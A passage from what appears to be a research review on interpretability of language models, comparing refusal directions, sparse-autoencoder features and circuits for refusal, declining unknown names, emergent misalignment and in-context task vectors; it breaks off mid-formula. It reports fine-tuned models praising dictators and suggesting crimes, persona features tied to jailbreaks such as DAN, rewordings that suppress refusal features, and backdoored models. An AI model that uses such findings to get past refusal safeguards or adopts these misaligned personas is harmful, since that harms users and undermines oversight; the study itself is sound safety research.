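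*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar split in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart in the middle layers. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal was small in the early layers and grew steadily towards the late ones. Its cosine similarity with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) studied 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and traced the recognition of harm to attention and the writing of refusal to MLP blocks. In six Qwen models that reason before answering, harm stayed detectable throughout the reasoning, but the MLP blocks pushed strongly towards refusal only at the start of the answer.

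Refusal also seems to have more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) described cones in which any direction can control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate mean-difference direction for each of 11 sets of prompts that a model should turn down. Some sets contained harmful prompts, while others contained prompts that were incomplete, asked for things the model cannot do, or assumed that it has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for harmful requests were more similar to each other than to the rest.

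At the strength Joad and colleagues used for their main comparison, steering with any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 per cent of the harmless ones. Steering this strongly can't reveal much about how the directions differ, because the model refuses almost everything. However, they report a similar trade-off at lower strengths, although some of the directions for harmless requests took effect more gradually.

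The directions did change how the model refused. The direction for prompts that assume the model has a body made it stress that it was not human, and the one for incomplete prompts made it briefly express confusion. With the direction for harmful requests removed, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete and impossible requests.

Comparing directions at only one layer can exaggerate such differences. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal direction for Belarusian closely matched the English one, while the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English direction at layer 30. But the Bashkir signal peaked later, at around layers 35 to 40, so the model represented something relevant to refusal in both languages, at different depths.

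### The features and components behind the direction

If the refusal direction corresponds to features that the model uses, a bottom-up search should be able to find them. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They first used attribution patching to estimate how much each dictionary feature affected whether the response started with "I", as in "I am sorry", or another word.

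Patching alone often picked irrelevant features. A refusal runs over many tokens, but the score depended on only two possible first words. A feature can favour one of those words over the other for reasons unrelated to refusal. The chosen features also had much less influence on refusals than the mean difference did.

The search worked well only after Yeo and colleagues restricted it to the few features in each layer whose decoder columns were most similar to the refusal direction. They then used patching to choose among those features. Similarity alone was enough in Llama but not in Gemma, so patching did help. But the restricted search could not find features far from the refusal direction, so the restriction guaranteed part of the agreement between the direction and the features.

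This objection applies less to the evidence on how the features affect each other. Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and they called these refusal features. They called the more specific ones harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times as large reduced it by 5 per cent in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama.

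The search did not require one group to influence the other, so this is good evidence that the model first detects harm, which then triggers refusal. Zhao and colleagues and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found the same order using directions. The labels are less certain because they depend on how many categories a feature appeared in, so a general harm feature would have counted as a refusal feature. The restricted search would also have missed any harm feature nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

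Yeo and colleagues also tested harmful requests reworded to seem innocent. When the model complied, the refusal features were 73 per cent less active in Gemma and 40 per cent less active in Llama than on a plainly worded version. When the model still refused, the reductions were 18 per cent in Gemma and 10 per cent in Llama. Successful rewordings also reduced the activity of the harm features, by 49 per cent in Gemma but only 10 per cent in Llama. The Llama result fits the idea that a model can stop refusing while still representing the request as harmful. In Gemma, the rewording seems to have weakened the representation of harm as well.

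Two other studies found refusal features without using the refusal direction to select them. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) picked features that were active on the words of a refusal and used them to steer Qwen3 models towards refusing. Joad and colleagues picked features that were active more often on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered. For each prompt, they summed the features' decoder columns, weighted by activity, and measured the cosine similarity between this sum and the mean difference. The similarities averaged 0.85 to 0.97 across the 11 kinds of refusal.

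This is close to what convergence predicts, which is that a steering vector is a short sum of meaningful features. The autoencoder also received only real activations, which avoids the problems Mayne and colleagues found. But the features and the mean difference come from similar contrasts between prompts, so they were bound to resemble each other somewhat. The features also help explain why the 11 directions differ. Some features appeared in all 11 sets and others in only one or a few, so each direction seems to combine shared features with ones specific to a topic or style.

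In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) searched four models for the attention and MLP blocks that write the refusal direction, treating each block as a whole. Intervening on 28 to 48 per cent of the blocks before a chosen layer had 88 to 101 per cent of the effect of intervening on the residual stream. Intervening on the remaining blocks had almost no effect in two models but a noticeable effect in the other two, which suggests that some models have backup components.

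That only slightly narrows down where the direction comes from, because 28 per cent of the earlier blocks is still a lot, and each block contains all the attention heads or all the neurons in its layer.

Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the direction. This may be compatible with the finding that MLP blocks write refusals, despite the apparent conflict. Siu and colleagues only examined blocks before the layer where they computed the direction, and much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at that depth could come from recognising harm.

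They also argue that the refusal direction is concentrated in about half of the residual stream's coordinates, as it would be if the stream had a privileged basis. The evidence is weak. The largest 51 to 54 per cent of the coordinates made up 95 per cent of the vector's squared length, but a random vector with normally distributed entries would need about 55 per cent to reach the same share.

### Different vectors, the same circuit

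Cheng and colleagues started from a refusal vector and traced its effects forward. They computed one such vector as the mean difference, trained a second to make the desired responses more likely, and trained a third to make those responses more likely relative to undesired ones. All three worked about equally well in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, but their pairwise cosines were only 0.10 to 0.42. In Qwen 3 8B they tested only the mean difference.

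Circuit analysis usually scores a single next token, which is too little to capture a refusal. Cheng and colleagues therefore treated every position in a response as a separate test. They compared the steered and unsteered models' predicted tokens at each position, skipped positions where these matched, and averaged each connection's score over the rest.

About a tenth of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85 per cent of the effect: 900 of 8,790 in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen. The connections outside this circuit recovered almost nothing.

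The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent expected for random circuits of the same size. Each vector also kept most of its effect when it could act only through a circuit found for one of the others, whereas a random circuit twice the size preserved less than 10 per cent of the effect.

It may seem puzzling that such different vectors act through the same connections. But as in the earlier example of (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), whose cosine is 0.1, later components may depend only on the part that the vectors share. More generally, suppose that two vectors of length 1 have a part s in common and are otherwise unrelated:

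u = s + a,  v = s + b

Let u = s + a and v = s + b be unit vectors, where s is the part they share. If s, a and b are at right angles to one another, the cosine of u and v is ‖s‖². A cosine of 0.1 then means the shared part has length of about 0.32, and a cosine of 0.42 means about 0.65. If the later layers respond to s and are largely unaffected by a and b, the two vectors will have nearly the same effect.

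Cheng and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. Setting about 85 per cent of a vector's coordinates to zero in Gemma, and 96 per cent in Llama, preserved most of its effect. The coordinates they kept for the three vectors overlapped more than expected by chance. They used the gradient to choose these coordinates, so the overlap suggests that the later layers are sensitive to much the same part of the residual stream whichever vector is added.

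The three methods were not fully independent. The second and third vectors were trained partly on responses from a model steered with the mean difference, which could have favoured vectors that act in the same way. Cheng and colleagues also tested only one layer in each model, adding all three vectors there.

Fixing all the attention weights at their unsteered levels reduced the steering vector's effect by only 8.83 per cent on average. Fixing the values that the heads copy reduced it by 64 per cent, and keeping the vector out of the inputs to the MLP blocks reduced it by 45 per cent. Steering therefore works mostly through what the heads copy and what the MLP blocks compute, and much less through which tokens the heads attend to.

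This is partly a consequence of adding the vector at every position. If we ignore normalisation, a head's output becomes

Σₛ A(t, s) · O V (h(s) + αv) = Σₛ A(t, s) · O V h(s) + α O V v

because the attention weights add up to 1. The last term is the same wherever the head looks. In ordinary refusal the evidence of harm is in particular words, so the heads may well have to attend to the right ones. The small role of attention weights under steering is weak evidence about their role in an ordinary refusal.

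Cheng and colleagues also used the term O V v to interpret what a head does with the vector, by checking which output words the term favoured. In Gemma, several heads favoured words such as "forbidding" and "never", even for a vector that did not favour any relevant words on its own. One head favoured synonyms of "forbidden" for all three vectors, while another favoured harm-related words for only two. These examples are only suggestive, because the researchers selected them from the top 20 words for each head.

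The biggest limitation is that these circuits come from steered runs, so they show how an added vector affects the output but not how an unsteered model gets from a harmful request to a refusal. Strong steering could act through connections that play little part in ordinary refusals.

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) set the strength of the refusal direction at one layer and token to its average for prompts that the model refuses. This raised the refusal rate by 29 percentage points on 100 new prompts, so the direction can cause refusals within its normal range. Setting it to its average for prompts that the model answers lowered the rate by only 6 points, so the model can mostly refuse without the direction at that layer and token.

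### Recognising unfamiliar names

Models also decline to answer when they lack knowledge. This behavior allows a second comparison, using features that researchers found separately. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for dictionary features that were active at the end of one kind of name but not the other.

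"Do I Know This Entity?" reports one feature that was active on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another that was active on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both features distinguished known from unknown names across all four types of name tested. Steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Steering with the known-name feature could make it invent facts about a player who does not exist. The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, so chat training seems to have reused features the base model already had.

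Ferrando and colleagues also used activation patching to study how the model recalls facts. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the end of the prompt. The unknown-name feature reduces the later heads' attention to the name. Steering with this feature therefore works through attention weights, unlike the refusal steering that Cheng and colleagues studied. This makes sense because a fact stored at one position is available only to heads that attend to that position.

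In 2025 Anthropic traced the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) summarises the results: both Gemma 2 and Claude decline by default, and features for familiar names suppress this default. The model can make something up when this mechanism misfires. Steering with single features in Gemma 2 and tracing a circuit in Claude led to much the same explanation.

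Che and Li cast doubt on how much the individual features contribute in Gemma. They reproduced the original steering result: with a strong push along the unknown-name feature, the model declined 79 per cent of questions about unfamiliar names, up from 33 per cent. But this push takes the feature far beyond any value they observed in ordinary use. When they instead set it to a high but normal value at the end of the name, the decline rate rose by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Setting it to the extreme value at that same token raised the rate by 12 points. (The original push changed more tokens, so 12 against 1.5 is the fairer comparison.)

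The test of the known-name feature used pairs of questions that differed only in how familiar the name was, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the familiar name. Copying the whole activation at the end of the familiar name into the other prompt improved accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-name feature lowered it by 0.2 points. Very little of the useful information at that position was therefore in the known-name feature.

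Che and Li then paired questions about known and unknown names, and measured how much of the difference in the model's behaviour each feature or direction could account for. In the installation test, they took a question about a known name and set the feature or direction to its value from the paired question about an unknown name. In the removal test, they did the reverse. In the rescue test, they changed the model at an earlier layer, then restored the feature or direction and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. A score of 1 means the feature or direction accounts for the whole difference.

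| What they changed | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Mean difference, known and unknown names | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Mean difference, known and unknown names | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement | Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

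None of the four single-feature scores is clearly different from zero. The mean differences had larger effects. In Llama, installing the unknown-name value was almost enough to make the model decline, but removing it made little difference, possibly because other components compensate. In Gemma, removing the value mattered more than installing it, although this result comes from only 148 pairs.

The last row comes from a different task, in which a tiny model matches a verb to its subject. There, a group of dictionary features at normal values can account for nearly all of the behaviour, so a larger group of features for unfamiliar names might do better than a single feature. An intervention at a single token can also miss features that matter in several places. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-name direction throughout the model, it declined to answer much less often.

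Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, worked backwards from the output. They scored each question by

Δ = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an abstention

where an abstention is a phrase such as "Don't know". The final residual stream is a sum, so Δ splits into contributions from individual heads and MLP blocks. Nguyen and colleagues gave each component an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to separate questions that have an answer from those that do not, while pushing all the gates first open and then closed. Components whose gates resisted this pressure formed the circuit.

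The circuit contained 2 to 12 per cent of the components in each of ten models, with a median of 5.2 per cent. Components that favoured answering built up their effect in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted later. On average, Δ still favoured answering for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the late correction is often too weak, but that can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the outputs of the abstaining components by as much as 1,000 barely reduced the number of unsupported answers. But multiplying those of the answering components by ten almost eliminated needless abstentions.

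This account is also the reverse of what researchers found in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining is the default. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions lacked necessary context or had no definite answer, while the earlier studies used unfamiliar names. The default may also vary between models. Kazei tested models on questions about events after their training cutoffs. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5 per cent, while Qwen3 1.7B declined about a third. Kazei attributes this to differences in post-training.

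### A feature for the first word

Kazei also broke down a direction for declining into dictionary features. The study put 784 factual questions to Qwen3 1.7B and recorded its activations just before the first word of each answer. It trained a probe to distinguish questions the model would decline from those it would get wrong. At the last layer, the probe was 7.4 points more accurate than the best classifier that used only information about the question. All 147 questions the model declined were about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all its responses to them began with something like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

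Kazei ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder in three ways: by how active they were when the encoder received the probe's direction, by how closely they aligned with that direction, and by how much more active they were on declined questions. Only feature 2191, which is associated with the word "As", was in the top eight each time. The other leading features corresponded to styles of writing, including hedging, official language and apology.

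On all 30 questions tested, which the model had originally answered wrongly, pushing along feature 2191 made a typical refusal opening the most likely first word. The apology feature was active on 97 per cent of declined questions, yet pushing along it never produced an apology. The direction's causal effect therefore seems to come from one of its several features. But Kazei did not test all the others in this way, and the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations.

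In Qwen, the probe's direction mostly controls the first word of the answer, and the rest follows from what the model has already written. When pushing the activations along this direction made the model begin with "As", it declined the question only about a third of the time and otherwise answered it. Writing the opening for the model, without changing its activations, had the same result.

The low-cosine puzzle appears here as well, since feature 2191 and the probe direction used for steering produced the same openings despite a cosine of only 0.25. After the last layer, only a normalisation step and the output matrix remain, so a vector favours "As" if it aligns with the output direction for that word more than with the directions for other words. Two vectors can both do this and still differ in most other respects. A third vector, which Kazei trained directly to produce refusal openings,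 was much closer to feature 2191, with a cosine of 0.64.

This matters for the studies of harmful requests, because several of them also measured refusal by its opening words. Yeo and colleagues chose features by their effect on the opening word "I", and Cheng and colleagues counted a response to a harmless request as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Features chosen or tested this way could represent how a refusal usually starts much more than the reasons for refusing. The risk probably differs between models. In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei's strongest intervention turned 87 per cent of wrong answers into full refusals, though it was many times larger than the model's normal activations.

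## Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. Its answers to questions unrelated to code then sometimes praised dictators or suggested crimes. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical, legal and financial advice. Most answers from such a model are still harmless. Betley and colleagues counted 20 per cent as misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6 per cent on a larger set they had fixed in advance.

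Developers train models to refuse, but these models express admiration for dictators without being trained to, so researchers have to explain why fine-tuning on a narrow task changes behavior outside that task. It helps that they can compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

### Features that strengthen and features that weaken

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model's middle layer. Then they gave both versions of the chat model 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

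The strongest of the ten features was called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Pushing the original GPT-4o along this feature's direction made it answer like a cartoon villain, and pushing misaligned versions the other way suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. Many of the other nine features were related to sarcasm or fiction.

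Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including bad ones. Bad advice about cars is more likely to come from a bad character, so training on it strengthens that character, and the model then gives bad answers on other topics too. They found some independent support for this when they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or DAN, the name of a well-known jailbreak.

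However, the toxic persona feature doesn't control all misaligned behaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

Some features also weakened during fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes one that is most active on the first token of an assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, without making the answers incoherent. Yet many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused only limited misalignment when the researchers steered the original model away from them. Restoring a feature can therefore correct misalignment even if losing that feature is not enough to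 cause it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the comparison in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17 to 35 per cent of its answers misaligned, and compared it with a version trained on good advice about the same subject. In all four models, the bad advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment, so Vetter and colleagues picked promising ones by reading their descriptions, then used these to steer models trained only on good advice.

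| Model | Features tested | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate from one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% |

The best Gemma 3 feature, active on attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "evil" mode, closely resembles the toxic persona in GPT-4o. The three best Gemma 2 features each produced a different kind of misalignment, from expressing a wish to be worshipped to asserting rigid rules about gender. Choosing features by meaning helped. In the three smaller models, the chosen features produced an average of 2 to 5 per cent misaligned answers at their best strengths, compared with 0.2 per cent or less for random features that had also changed a lot.

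Steering could also reduce misalignment to about 1 per cent, but the features that caused the most misalignment did not always reduce it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the strongest of these failed to reduce it across subjects. The size of a feature's change also did not predict how well it steered.

Vetter and colleagues then tried to raise the activity of these features by training. For each of 23 features, they fine-tuned the models on the thousand documents, out of a million from the web, that activated it most. This raised the activity of 21 features. But for the three features they followed up, training on human-written documents did not make the models misaligned without also making many of their answers incoherent. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same documents did produce misalignment without this widespread incoherence, in up to 10.8 per cent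 of answers. A rise in a persona feature's activity is therefore not enough to predict misalignment, although raw web pages are unusual training data for a chat model.

### One direction from different training data

Comparing features before and after fine-tuning is similar to a top-down method. If the dictionary reconstructs the activations of both models well, the features whose activity changes most are the largest terms in the mean difference between the two models. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), by Arditi and Chen, uses this connection by projecting the mean difference between a fine-tuned model and the original onto a dictionary to see which features it contains. Arditi and Chen found features for villains and for gaslighting in Llama and Qwen, and three of the four Llama features that worked for Vetter and colleagues overlap with Arditi and Chen's.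 The method guarantees that these features resemble the mean difference, but not that a single feature will steer the model, so the steering results are better evidence than the resemblance.

Other researchers worked with directions alone. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, credits Soligo, Turner and colleagues with showing in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different narrow data converge on nearly the same direction. Soligo and colleagues also used such directions to suppress misalignment across models. Nadaf checked the convergence in three versions of Qwen2.5 14B, which other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The changes in the three models' activations had an agreement score of 0.90, where 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of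 matching size.

That is a large gap, but random changes are an easy baseline to beat. All three models learned to give advice, which may also have made their changes similar. A comparison with models trained on good advice would show how much of the 0.90 is specific to misalignment. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning leaves such strong traces that activation differences on the first few tokens of random text can reveal the subject of the training. They warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for ordinary fine-tuning. The same warning applies to the feature comparisons, because any method can easily find a change this strong.

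*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, describes directions for character traits that researchers can use to monitor or change a model's character. These persona vectors play much the same role as the toxic persona feature, but the researcher names the trait before finding the vector. According to Nadaf, when Chen and colleagues penalised a trait's direction during training, the model came to represent the trait along other directions instead.

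### Attention heads that three models share

Models that share a direction may still produce it in different ways. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations.

For each model they first computed a mean difference v between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then ran the original model on the same prompts, replaced the output of one head with its output in the fine-tuned model, and measured how far this turned the residual stream towards v at layer 23:

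score of a head = cos(h with the head replaced, v) − cos(h, v)

They scored all 368 heads before that layer and kept the top five for each model. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, and each pair of models shared seven of their top ten heads. All the chosen heads came from six layers. Even if drawn only from the 96 heads in those layers, three random sets of five would have about 0.01 heads in common on average.

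Haseeb and Tahir then let the fine-tuned models write their own answers, but replaced the outputs of the five heads with those from the original model. The first three numeric columns show the share of misaligned answers. The last column shows the five heads' combined shift towards v, divided by the full difference between the fine-tuned model and the original.

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced | Share of the turn towards v |
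|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 22% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 48% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 52% |

Five heads account for much of the misalignment in two of the models. They account for less in the third, where they also contribute least to the direction. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

They also transferred the outputs of the three shared heads from one model to another and measured how strongly the second model preferred misaligned answers to aligned ones. On average, the transferred outputs restored between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect of the model's own heads. The heads seem to function similarly in all three models, at least when the answers are fixed in advance.

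Haseeb and Tahir conclude that the models share heads that matter for misalignment, but they do not claim to have found a complete circuit. They left out the MLP blocks and did not trace connections. A head's output can also differ between two models because its input differs, so these heads may only pass on a change that training made earlier in the network.

The result is also weaker evidence that top-down and bottom-up methods agree than it appears, because the search for heads began with a top-down direction. The search would have missed any head that caused misalignment without turning the residual stream towards v. All three directions also came from the same pairs of answers, which the medical model had written, so some overlap between the lists was likely. The drop in misaligned answers is more independent evidence, because the search did not guarantee that replacing the heads would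 change what the models wrote.

### Removing a subspace from activations and from the gradient

Nadaf looked for the source of misalignment in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful, so any difference in activations came from the description. For each of four subjects, including medicine and code, Nadaf found the four directions that captured most of this difference. These directions span a subspace, the set of all vectors made by combining them. The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance.

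Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, this means replacing h with

h′ = h − UUᵀh

This intervention reduced the share of the fine-tuned model's answers that were misaligned from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding a vector from the persona subspace to the original model caused up to 45.4 per cent of its answers to be misaligned, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

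But Nadaf got a different result by removing the same subspace from the training gradient, which prevented the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along it. The rate was 26.6 per cent with this restriction and 26.7 per cent without it.

This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose that a component multiplies its internal activations z by a matrix W and adds the result to the stream. Its contribution inside the subspace is UᵀWz. The restriction means that a change ΔW in the matrix satisfies UᵀΔW = 0, so after training the contribution is

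Uᵀ(W + ΔW)z′ = UᵀWz′

where z′ is the new value of z. The matrix still writes to the subspace exactly as before, but training elsewhere in the network can change what it receives. For example, a neuron might already push the model towards a reckless persona whenever it is active. If training changes earlier layers so that the neuron's activation rises from 1 to 3, its push triples, although its output vector hasn't changed at all.

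Another of Nadaf's experiments is consistent with this. When the matrices could change only along the subspace, 11.5 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Changes along the subspace can therefore produce some misalignment, but the model can also become misaligned without them.

The subspace seems to be something emergent misalignment must pass through while the model is learning, but calling it "the mechanism" would be too strong. Knowing this does not identify which weights changed or how they made the subspace more active. The subspace also matters less once training is over. When Nadaf removed it from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only 36 per cent. The remaining misalignment may arise through other routes, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

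The two experiments are also hard to compare directly. They differed in more than the place of removal, because Nadaf trained seven kinds of weight matrix in the activation experiment but only two in the gradient experiment. The activation experiment also eliminated the narrow behaviour. On questions about the training topic, the share of answers giving the kind of bad advice the model had learned fell from 90 per cent to zero. This is hard to interpret because Nadaf scored both behaviours on the same alignment scale, but the intervention may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. That would prevent misalignment even if the subspace were not specific to it. These results all come from a single model.

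Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They studied emergent misalignment and two other kinds of deliberately altered model: models with backdoors, which misbehave only after a trigger, and models that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This fits the gradient result, because reusing existing neurons leaves little need to learn new output vectors.

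### Where the four accounts meet

The feature, direction and neuron accounts all suggest that fine-tuning draws on something the model could already do. For features, the method partly guaranteed this result, because a dictionary trained on the original model cannot contain a feature that forms only later. Steering experiments provide better evidence, because models that had never seen the harmful data became misaligned when steered along a persona feature or Nadaf's subspace. The study of attention heads leaves the question open, because it shows where the fine-tuned models differ from the original but not what those heads did before fine-tuning.

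Results from both features and directions also indicate that misalignment involves a move away from the usual assistant. OpenAI and Vetter et al. found that assistant features weakened, and Nadaf's subspace had an average cosine of 0.57 with a direction for the assistant persona. But the misalignment rate was still zero when Nadaf removed only the part of the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction, so removing the overlap with that direction was not necessary to prevent misalignment.

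The accounts differ most on how many features or directions are involved. Soligo and colleagues describe one shared direction, whereas the feature studies found several features with different effects. Both could be right, since a mean difference adds up everything that changes on average. If fine-tuning strengthens both a villain feature and a sarcasm feature, the mean difference is still a single direction, and researchers who have only that direction will miss that it combines two behaviours. This would also explain why no single feature matched the behaviour of a whole model.

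The circuit account is the least developed. Wang and colleagues suggest that circuits may be needed to explain how the persona features interact with each other and with the prompt, but the shared heads do not yet explain this. Haseeb and Tahir worked with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and did not test whether the heads feed anything like the toxic persona feature, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Ranking the heads by how much each increases the model's preference for misaligned answers, without using the direction v, would make the comparison more independent. Haseeb and Tahir already measure that preference. If the same three heads ranked highest, the circuit and the direction would support each other much more strongly.

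## Tasks shown by example, sentiment and tool calls

Researchers who studied refusal and emergent misalignment usually found a direction first and then looked for the components behind it. Those who studied in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, have often worked in the opposite order. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model can continue with "slow" without being told to give opposites. Researchers found attention heads that carry information about such tasks, then added up the heads' outputs to make a direction.

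### Two ways to build a vector for a task

Todd and colleagues introduced these directions, called function vectors, in 2024. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, built them for 12 models. They recorded each head's average output ā on prompts that demonstrate a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed what the task was, and ran the model on them with one head's output set to ā. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer y:

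score of a head = P(y, with the head set to ā) − P(y)

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top 2 per cent of heads:

v = Σ ā

When Yin and Steinhardt added v to the residual stream a third of the way through each model, most models regained most of the accuracy they had lost to the shuffling.

Liu and colleagues introduced in-context vectors, which a researcher builds by running the model on contrasting texts, such as a toxic sentence and a polite version of it, and turning the differences in activations into a vector for every layer. The method does not require a search for attention heads.

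*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon et al., 2024) compares function vectors and in-context vectors in Llama 2-Chat 7B. Four of its tasks had precise answers: giving a word's opposite, giving a synonym, capitalising a word and naming a country's capital. Two required a change of style: making a toxic sentence polite and continuing a negative sentence in a positive way. In-context vectors helped with the precise tasks, but function vectors did much better on all four. In-context vectors did better on both style tasks, and function vectors even made the model less likely to continue a negative sentence positively.

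In-context vectors were also less dependable. Their effect on sentiment varied widely with the examples used to create them, and some stopped working in ordinary prose. Applying them too strongly made the model's output repetitive.

Brumley and colleagues found a likely reason for the split. For each task, they added up the causal effects of the 20 most important heads. Function vectors worked well on tasks with a large total, such as capitals, and badly on tasks with a small total, such as toxic sentences. If a task doesn't depend mainly on a small group of heads, summing the outputs of the top few will miss most of the computation.

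Part of the gap may come from how they applied the vectors. They tried several strengths of in-context vector and kept the best, but did not vary the strength of the function vectors. They also added in-context vectors at every layer but function vectors at only one. When they added function vectors at two middle layers, results on the style tasks improved by up to 21 per cent.

The study compared how well the vectors worked, not whether they contained the same features. Later work came closer to answering the question of shared features.

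### What a function vector contains

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, rewrote task vectors as sums of dictionary features. Their task vectors are similar to function vectors, but they averaged the whole residual stream at the arrows in the examples instead of choosing attention heads. Encoding these vectors with a sparse autoencoder failed, much as it did for Mayne and colleagues. In Gemma 1 2B, the encoder produced more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the rebuilt vector was weaker than the original.

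They therefore used the encoder's output only as a starting point. They adjusted the feature strengths θ to minimise

L(Dθ) + λ‖θ‖₁

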